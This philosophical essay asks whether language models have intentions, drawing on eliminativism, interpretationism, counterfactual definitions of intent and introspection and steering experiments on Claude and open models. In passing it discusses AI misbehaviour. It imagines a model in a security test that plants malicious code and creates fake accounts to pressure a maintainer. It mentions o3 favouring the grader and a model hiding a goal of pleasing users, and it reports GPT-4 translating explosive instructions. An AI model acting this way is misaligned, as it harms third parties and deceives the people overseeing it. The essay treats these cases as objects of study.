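They built a small network to support the second step. It had 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. They trained it to classify 16 statements as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false), each coded as a string of 16 ones and zeros. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

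If each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, this network stores everything it has learned in 68 connection weights and five biases (numbers added to the units' inputs). Each of these 73 numbers helps store many statements, and every answer depends on many of the numbers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that cats have fur played a role when the network judged that dogs have fur.

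Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new statement, whereas in a conventional model of memory one could point to the added item. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and countless others could too, but Ramsey and colleagues think these networks share no feature that a theory of networks could use to group them. Folk psychology, by contrast, treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports predictions.

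The last step depends on how different the old and new descriptions are. Astronomers still believed in planets after they gave up Ptolemy's theory of them, but chemists concluded that phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, had never existed. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding which case a new theory resembles is a judgement call. They also leave open whether human memory works like their network, and argue only that if it does, there is reason to doubt that beliefs exist.

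One could object that each belief is its own pattern of activity in the network's four hidden units, such as (21, 75, 73, 12) for "Dogs have fur." Ramsey and colleagues reply that people keep thousands of beliefs for years without using them, whereas a network has only one pattern at a time. A belief could instead be a lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern, but they argue that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is idle.

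The argument would count equally against intentions. Bratman could give up his plan to meet his friend and keep his plan to fly home, and the plan to fly is what leads him to call a cab. If a network has no states that can change or act separately, nothing in it could work the way these plans do.

### Separate states in shared units

Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be seriously undermined if networks turned out to store propositions separately in some hidden way. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues left it to their critics to show that networks do anything similar.

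A small calculation shows how separate states can share the same units. Let p be the strength of Alice's wish to send emails and q the strength of her wish to see her assistant. Suppose a network holds them in two units, a and b:

a = p + q

b = p − q

If the two wishes have strengths p = 3 and q = 1, the two units have activities a = 4 and b = 2. Each unit's activity depends on both wishes, so neither unit represents just one. Subtracting 3 from both units gives a = 1 and b = −1, which reduces p to zero and leaves q at 1. Each wish can therefore change without the other, but someone who examined the units one at a time would not find separate wishes, because the wishes are directions in the network's activity rather than parts of the network.

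The directions that researchers find in language models are states of this kind. The tool-call vector is spread over the residual stream, yet adding it changes whether the model calls a tool. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a particular representation played a role in a particular task, which is the sort of question that Ramsey and colleagues thought made no sense. They found that Claude's representation of Spanish affected which author it named but not the language in which it continued a passage.

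This is good evidence that states can share units and still be separable. It doesn't refute the whole argument, because Ramsey and colleagues limited their claim to networks in which nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition. Language models may not be networks of that kind.

The directions also fall short of what the argument requires, because they are found in a model's temporary activity, whereas Ramsey and colleagues were mainly concerned with lasting beliefs, which a network stores in its weights. Hase and colleagues were able to edit a fact in almost any layer, but this doesn't show that the model stored the fact separately. The difference between temporary activity and lasting storage matters less for intentions, since an intention to finish a task only has to last as long as the task. A transformer also keeps a separate state for every token position, so the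 objection that a network has only one pattern at a time is weak here.

A bigger difficulty is that a direction for "Spanish" or for calling a tool is not a complete thought, such as "take a cab after meeting my friend". Someone who thinks intentions need separate inner states would also want evidence of how a model combines concepts into a plan, but the J-lens doesn't show how the concepts it reveals are related.

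### Intentions as patterns in behaviour

Steerable directions also can't show whether folk psychology requires separate inner states. Interpretationists say it doesn't. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances, and is easy to use.

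One argument compares a falling apple with a person buying coffee. Saying that the apple wants to reach the ground predicts nothing unless we can tell independently when apples have this desire. The desire for coffee predicts that the person will stop after several cups and may want more tomorrow. Atomic physics could in principle predict the person's behavior more precisely, but nobody could do the calculation. On this view, the person has desires and the apple doesn't because attributing desires helps us predict only the person's behavior, and no particular neuron has to correspond to the desire for coffee.

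In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) calls theories like this "shallow", while "deep" theories require internal states that represent the world and take part in reasoning. The best-known shallow theory is that of Daniel Dennett, who also rejected the Cartesian theatre. He described three ways to predict what a system will do. We can use the laws of physics, assume that the system will work as designed, or work out what it would be rational to do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. He called the last the intentional stance. It is the only practical choice when playing against a chess computer, because the player has to consider what the computer wants to capture and which threats it has noticed.

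For Dennett, beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, which an observer can miss or get wrong, but the system need not represent them explicitly. He also warned against attributing more to a system than we need to predict its behaviour. We might treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something steady, but it can't tell rooms from boilers, so we shouldn't say that it has beliefs about rooms.

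If interpretationists are right, distributed activity does not prevent a system from having intentions, and the lack of separate beliefs in the 1990 network would not matter even if human memory worked the same way. Alice is a harder case for them. They can look at more of her behaviour, such as whether she goes straight to her assistant's desk and forgets the emails. But if nothing she did or would have done distinguished the two desires, they would have to say there was no fact about which one moved her. Frankish accepts that we sometimes think of beliefs as separate states that people gain, recall and lose one at a time, which he explains by a second kind of belief that depends on language and is unique to humans.

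### A machine that looks up its answers

The standard objection to judging by behaviour alone comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply next to it. From outside, it would seem as intelligent as a person, but the people who wrote the table did all the thinking. If the machine has no intentions, behaviour isn't enough to show that a system has them, and we also have to know how the system produces that behaviour.

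Lederman and Mahowald answer a simpler version of this objection with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that they treat as a lookup table. Even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, describing it as a table would predict its behaviour better than attributing intentions to it, because the table description can explain its characteristic mistakes. Interpretationists can therefore deny that ELIZA has intentions.

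This answer doesn't work for Block's machine, since a complete table would make no such mistakes. An interpretationist could accept that the machine has intentions and doubt our intuitions about something nobody could build. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10^300 possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

A better answer is that an explanation should do more than predict conversation. Lederman and Mahowald quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought that attributing mental states to a machine was useful when it helped us understand the machine's structure or how to repair it. Changing one entry in Block's table would change only one reply, whereas a person who stops believing that a hotel is open will tell friends something different, book elsewhere and catch a different train. Attributing a belief to the table would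 therefore mislead anyone who tried to repair it. Claude is more like the person in this respect, because swapping "France" for "China" affected its answers to several kinds of question.

On this answer, outward behaviour alone doesn't determine whether a network has intentions. Experiments inside the network are also relevant, because they can show whether one change has many appropriate effects. It doesn't matter where in the network the change is made.

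### A definition that mentions no location

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by what an agent would do if it could get an outcome some other way. Suppose an agent chooses action a and could have chosen action a′. In the simplest case, it intended a to cause outcome o if a′ would have been at least as good with o guaranteed:

expected value of a ≤ expected value of a′ with o guaranteed

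Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour's car. Suppose the insurance payment is worth 50 to Bob, losing the garage costs him 20, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 30 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

| Guaranteed if Bob leaves the garage alone | Value of leaving it | Value of burning it | Did he intend this outcome? |
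|---|---|---|---|
| The insurance payment | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| The destruction of the car | 0 | 30 | No |

Bob would no longer want to start the fire if the payment were certain anyway, but he would still want to if the car were certain to be destroyed. Like Cohen and Levesque's logic, the definition therefore separates what an agent intends from the side effects it foresees. It also counts steps towards a goal as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if someone had already brought them.

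The definition doesn't refer to any place inside the agent. Ward and colleagues draw the agent's whole decision as one point in a diagram. For an outcome to be intended, one or more arrows must lead from that point to the outcome, and from the outcome to something the agent values. The definition therefore applies in the same way whether one unit or a million produced the decision.

The definition does require values and beliefs, however. Ward and colleagues apply it to the world as the agent sees it. They describe a man on his way to kill his uncle who accidentally runs over a pedestrian he doesn't realise is his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him by running him over. If we can't say what a network believes or values, we can't apply this version of the definition to it.

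Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. The two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice under any such change and switches only when it gains by doing so. They apply the behavioural version to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. In training, one agent had always found the coin at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it had intended to get the coin.

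The test can go wrong if guaranteeing the outcome also changes something else. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. But GPT-4 probably refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

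The behavioural version is also very broad. By this test, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it stops heating when something else warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a wide range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. They define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future, so an agent could pass their test without keeping to a plan or ruling out options that conflict with it.

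We also can't tell from their definition which desire moved Alice. Suppose sending the emails and seeing her assistant are each worth 4 to her, and the trip itself is worth -3. Either would be reason enough to go, and together they make the trip worth 5. If she were guaranteed one of them at home, staying would be worth only 4, but if she were guaranteed both, it would be worth 8. In such cases, the full definition counts outcomes as intended if they belong to the smallest set that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good. By that definition, Alice intended both, even if the wish to send emails played no part in her decision.

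To find out whether a wish played a part in her decision, we would need evidence about the process that produced the decision. In a network with a separate state for each wish, a researcher could suppress the wish to see the assistant and hold the wish to send emails at its original level, since it might otherwise grow stronger in the absence of the other. If the network still chose to go, the wish to send emails was already strong enough to produce that choice, and if it chose to stay, the wish was too weak.

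## Do today's language models have intentions, and whose would they be?

To separate two wishes in this way, a researcher would first have to find states in the network that work as wishes or intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether today's language models have any, and about what kind of evidence could show that they do.

People disagree partly because they use the word "intention" differently. *Intention Collapse* (2026) uses it for the rich internal state a model is in before it produces words, and describes writing as a step that discards most of that state. In this sense, every model that writes has intentions, because some internal state always comes before the words. Most philosophers mean something narrower, such as the kind of state Bratman describes.

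### Can a model answer a question without intending to?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attribute more to language models than most philosophers do. In *Going Whole Hog*, they start from ordinary descriptions of what chatbots do. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, summarise the argument as saying that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. On the account of desire that Cappelen and Dever use, a system has desires if it has enough of the typical features of desire. These include doing what it believes will bring about an outcome, attending to reasons for the outcome, and noticing information that bears on it. Taking pleasure in the outcome is another typical feature, but a system could have desires without it.

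Sceptics such as the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors deny that models produce language with any communicative intention. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues from ambiguous words. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and on this view her intention determines which. The paper argues that the same holds for words in general, so if models lack such intentions, their sentences have no literal meaning, however well readers understand them.

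One side argues that models have real mental states because they give real answers, while the other argues that they can't give real answers because they lack intentions. Neither argument should persuade someone who rejects its premise, so independent evidence is needed. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) looked for that evidence inside the models. It replied to the sceptics that models' words come from structured internal states, and considered it probable that models plan in some implicit way. The rhyme experiments have since supported the claim about planning for at least some models.

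But a state that determines whether "bat" means the animal is not enough for a communicative intention. On the traditional account, someone who asserts something intends the listener to believe it. A researcher could test whether a model has such an intention by varying what the reader seems to know. If it does, the model should say less when the reader already believes the point, and try other words when the reader has misunderstood. Many chatbots do this, but a model could have learned the pattern from conversations between people who had these intentions, without having them itself.

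### Stable states and stable behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein split the question into whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident that models do represent the world. One of their examples is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Using probes on the model's internal activity, researchers could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

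They find the second question harder. They cite coding agents as evidence of stable dispositions, because these agents break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when a step fails. But they also note that users set the agents' goals, each session normally starts from nothing, and training may produce only a patchwork of tendencies. The first objection seems weak, since an employee who writes a report at her manager's request still intends to write it.

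Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, because a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each session is a separate agent, so that a model playing chess has no interest in the poem it wrote yesterday. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, and the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. The second reply needs independent evidence, since a hidden goal could explain almost any inconsistency. It would be stronger if the proposed goal predicted which answers change and which stay the same, as the grader's wishes did for o3. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence on action is still inconclusive.

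Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a model can settle such questions without much more work on behaviour. They cite the Othello model, where probes give very different results depending on whether researchers label the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". A probe's success therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of concepts.

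Friedman and Duede also ask how a probe could tell believing something from accepting it for a practical purpose. A lawyer, for example, may act in court as if her client is innocent without believing it. The two states can look alike in a single setting and differ visibly only when the stakes or the evidence change. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary the prompts, the tools, the earlier conversation and the training, and to see how behaviour changes. The same advice applies to intentions, because a state that resists reconsideration looks like any other until somebody gives the agent a reason to reconsider. But an agent that keeps to its plan may act identically to one that works out the same plan afresh at every step, and a researcher would have to look inside them to tell them apart.

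### States that resemble intentions

The philosopher Iwan Williams compares particular internal states of language models with human intentions in *Intention-like representations in language models?*. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he said that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while intentions are supposed to make the world fit them. For example, believing that there is beer in the fridge is different from intending to put some there.

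Williams checks two kinds of state against five features of intentions. One is the function vector, which represents a task. If a prompt lists "rich, poor, young, old" and ends with "up", a model will usually continue with "down". Researchers extracted a vector from the activity behind this behaviour. When they inserted it while a model processed the single word "common", the model wrote "rare". The other kind is the output feature, such as the feature for "rabbit" that was active in Claude before it wrote the second line of the carrot couplet.

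| Feature of intentions | What it involves | Williams's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Pushing behaviour towards an outcome | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distality | Concerning actions that come later | Fairly strong |
| Abstraction | Leaving details open | Fairly strong |
| Commitment | Settling on one option and sticking to it | Weakest |
| Planning | Prompting means and constraining other intentions | Fairly strong for output features |

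How models are trained and used complicates the question of whether function vectors have a directive function. While a model is still reading a prompt, a function vector may only describe the task, because the model isn't yet producing anything. And if training only rewarded the model for predicting existing text, the vector's ability to direct writing could be a side effect, like the noise a heart makes as it performs its function of pumping blood. Williams thinks this objection has less force for models whose training included generating text.

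Williams finds the clearest difference in commitment. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and both influenced the words that followed. He says models seem to bias outcomes without committing to one, which is closer to conflicting desires than to an intention.

Friedman and Duede reply that people plan with fallbacks in mind. Someone with a Plan B often carries out Plan A in a way that keeps Plan B available, so the influence of a second option does not show a lack of commitment to the first. This is a fair point against inferring too much from two active features, but it doesn't quite fit the rhyme case. A person switches to Plan B when something goes wrong with Plan A, whereas a model may end up with "habit" because the software happened to draw a different word earlier in the line. A better test would compare the two features after that draw. If the words already written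 favour "rabbit" and the "habit" feature becomes inactive, the model has settled on "rabbit", though only with the help of its own text.

### Words placed in the model's mouth

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from Anthropic. Many developers can write the start of a model's reply themselves, which is called prefilling, and the model then continues as if the words were its own. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this to ask whether Claude could tell words it had meant to say from words that someone else had supplied:

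1. Show Claude a sentence and ask what word comes to mind.

2. Supply an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer.

3. In the next turn, ask whether Claude meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

4. Repeat the test, but add a vector for "bread" to Claude's activity at the tokens of the original sentence, before the supplied answer.

Lindsey got the vector by recording Claude's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Without the vector, Claude typically called the answer an accident, but with it, Claude disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

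Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another Claude model judged the replies. A vector for an unrelated word served as a control, to check that the effect depended on the match and not just on any disturbance. Adding the supplied word's vector during the later question instead of the original sentence had no similar effect. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and smaller in several other Claude models.

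This is good evidence that Claude's verdict on a word depends partly on its internal state before the word appeared. Claude seems to check the word against that earlier state rather than relying only on the visible text. Lindsey calls this state a prior "intention", meaning roughly the model's prediction of what it would say.

Claude's prediction of what it would have said is enough to explain the result. Someone who hears a recording of their own voice ordering coffee may say "I'd never have ordered that" because they know they always drink tea. They can say this without remembering what they intended to order. The vector may also have made bread seem a natural association with the sentence, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable answer when Claude looked back. And the experimenter wrote the answer, so the earlier state never had to guide any behaviour. A stronger test would let Claude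 carry on after the supplied word without asking about it. If Claude returned to the word it had been about to say, and altering the earlier state changed which word it returned to, the state would be functioning more like an intention.

The result also doesn't mean that Claude can describe its internal states reliably. In a related experiment, Lindsey told Claude that a "thought" might have been inserted into its activity and asked whether it noticed one. Even at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept in only about 20% of trials, though it never reported one in 100 trials where nothing had been inserted. Detection worked best about two thirds of the way through the model, while the disowning effect peaked slightly over halfway. Lindsey therefore suspects that Claude has several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to observe its own states.

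Others have reproduced the detection result in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) altered Qwen-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, so any later detection had to rely on stored states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model and found that the models often detected an insertion but named the wrong concept. A model might therefore disown a supplied word because of a general signal that something is wrong, without any record of the word it was going to say. The control with unrelated words suggests that Claude's check is more specific than that. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that shallow side effects of the method could still explain some of the models' reports.

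### What the evidence shows on each test

An intention should settle a question, such as what to write about. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something like this using prompts that left the topic open. Models trained further as assistants had already narrowed down the topic before producing their first token, while base models, which have learned only to predict text, had not. When the researchers started the reply on a different topic, the assistant models became less certain about the tokens that followed.

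However, narrowing the outcomes is not enough to settle a question. A loaded die nearly always lands on six without having decided to. Once a model has settled a question, an unsupported claim in favour of the other option should make little difference. The maze-playing model did poorly on this test, since adding one sentence often changed its move even when its original preference was strong. There is therefore fairly good evidence that models settle on things in advance, but much less evidence that they then treat them as settled.

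Coding agents provide the best evidence of persistence. They check whether a step worked and try again if it didn't, as Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention requires. But the user's request stays in the input throughout, so the agent could be forming the same aim again at every step instead of keeping it. To test this, a researcher could wait until an agent has announced which of two equally good fixes it will use, then block its access to the announcement but not to the states it has stored since. If the agent still used the chosen fix far more than half the time, those later states would be carrying the choice.

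Persistence can also fail over a long conversation. Friedman and Duede describe experiments in which researchers asked models for their views and then had the models debate, read or do research. Both the stated views and related choices, such as whether to pick reusable cutlery, shifted afterwards. Some of these shifts may be sensible, since good arguments should sometimes change a plan. A shift would count against persistence only if it followed material that gave no reason to reconsider.

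The case for means-end reasoning is stronger. A coding agent that needs a program to pass its tests will look for the bug, edit the right file and run the tests again, and it changes these steps when the results change. There is also some evidence of means-end reasoning inside models. Williams points to a circuit in Claude in which a feature for rhyming with "it" activated features for suitable words, including "rabbit". Maar and colleagues found that steering a model towards a new rhyme also changed the words leading up to it, though Hanna and Ameisen's results make it doubtful that those words always prepare for the rhyme. The behavioural evidence is currently better than the mechanistic evidence and covers much longer plans.

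Consistency is the test with the least direct evidence. Two incompatible rhyme words can be active in a model at once, just as an undecided person can have two incompatible desires. The test is whether the conflict goes away once the model settles on one. A researcher could give an agent two tasks when it can only complete one, for instance because each needs all of the remaining budget. An agent with intentions should normally drop one task or ask which to do before it spends half the budget on each.

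### When a model does what it calls harmful

A hypothetical case shows how hard these tests can be to apply. Suppose during a security test, a model submits malicious code to a real software project and creates fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Researchers then replay the scenario and tell the model that the target is a real, unrelated person, but the model still attacks just as often. When they ask it separately, it usually says such an attack would be harmful.

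A model this inconsistent could still have intentions, because judging that an action is harmful is different from intending not to do it. People often do things that they call wrong, and we don't usually infer that they acted without intentions. The attack also looks like means-end reasoning, since the fake accounts would help to get the code accepted.

The replays would be evidence against a working intention to avoid harming real people. On Bratman's account, a model with such an intention would rule out the attack once it learned that the target was real. If being told this makes no difference, the model may have no such intention, something may be stopping the intention from affecting what it does, or the model may doubt what the researchers told it.

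The replays would not show whether the model intends the harm itself or only foresees it as a side effect, like the destruction of the neighbour's car in the insurance example. A researcher could add a legitimate way to finish the task and replay the scenario. If the attacks stopped, the model had probably attacked as a means of finishing the task. If they continued, we would need to look for another aim, or for a habit that no longer depended on the task.

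### Whose intention would it be?

So far "the model" has meant whatever produces the text, but this could be at least three things: the weights, one running conversation, or the character the text portrays.

The weights stay the same while thousands of conversations run on them, some with opposite aims. The model may be helping a buyer get a low price in one conversation while helping the seller get a high one in another. If both plans belonged to the weights, the weights would constantly hold conflicting intentions. General tendencies, such as that of the later versions of o3 to side with the grader, more plausibly belong to the weights. Unlike an intention to book a flight, which ends when the flight is booked, such a tendency lasts until someone retrains the model.

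Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session is a separate agent avoids the conflict between buyer and seller. An intention would then last as long as the conversation that contains it. This persistence is unusual, because a standard transformer can recompute its internal states from the weights and the text so far. If an engineer copied the text of a half-finished task to a second computer with the same weights, both copies could continue the plan. There would be two agents with the same past, and one could give up the plan while the other completed it.

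The third candidate comes from an account of models as role-players, which G. and Lindsey trace to the writer Janus (2022) and to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues (2023). On this view, a model is a simulator that can produce any of the characters it has learned from its training text, and the helpful assistant is one of them. A related proposal for how this could work is that a model sometimes infers roughly what a writer believes, wants and intends in order to predict what they will write next. These inferred states then shape the text, much as a real writer's states would.

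A network could contain a representation of an intention that isn't its own. To continue a story in which a butler plans to poison the duke, a model may need to represent the plan and use it to guide everything the butler says. Researchers could find that representation and steer it to change the dialogue. We would still say that the butler intends to kill the duke, just as we would if a novelist had written the scene.

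In an example from Shanahan and his colleagues, a chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object. If the software generates the final answer again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. The rules require a player to choose an object at the start. The character claims to have done this, but the model had only narrowed down the possibilities without settling on one.

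G. and Lindsey argue that further training changes a model's relation to the assistant. They had five assistant models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts and measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. Each model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no such difference on the same texts. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

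G. and Lindsey also had the assistant version of Llama write as one character and read as another. The model was more certain when the two characters matched, and most certain when both were the default assistant. They see this as a shift from simulating a character towards "enaction", in which the model treats the character's words as its own actions.

These results are good evidence that the assistant has a special place among the characters these models can produce, but weaker evidence that its intentions belong to the model. An actor who has played Hamlet a thousand times will be surest of Hamlet's lines, especially in his own delivery, but he does not share Hamlet's intentions. G. and Lindsey also found part of a simpler explanation. When recent tokens have been easy to predict, the model becomes more certain about the next one, and this happens to some extent even in a base model. Some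 of what looks like the model recognising its own actions may therefore be a response to predictable text.

The choice of bearer changes what an experimenter should look for as a sign of persistence.

| Bearer | How long an intention could last | A sign that it has lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Until retraining | The same aim appears in unrelated conversations |
| One conversation | Until the conversation ends or loses the relevant text | The plan survives delays and obstacles in that conversation |
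| A character | As long as something portrays the character | The aim returns with the character, even in a new conversation |

Whose intentions they are also affects how inconsistent the model in the hypothetical attack would be. Suppose the researchers ask about harm in a separate conversation. If each conversation is its own agent, one agent carries out the attack and another condemns it, and neither contradicts itself. If the intentions belong to the weights, the same weights are behind both the attack and the condemnation. If they belong to a character, the answer depends on whether the same character appears in both conversations, and a hacker in a security test may differ a good deal from an assistant answering a question about ethics.

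For a task such as fixing a program, the intention seems to belong most plausibly to the conversation. Clearing the text normally ends the pursuit, even though the weights remain and the character can return the next day with no trace of the plan. But many agents now save notes for a later session. Suppose a model reads "finish the tests, then update the manual" in a new session the next day and does so. If intentions belong to the character, this is one intention carried out over two days. If they belong to the conversation, the first agent's intention ended with its session, and a second agent formed its own after reading the note, like a colleague taking over a shift.
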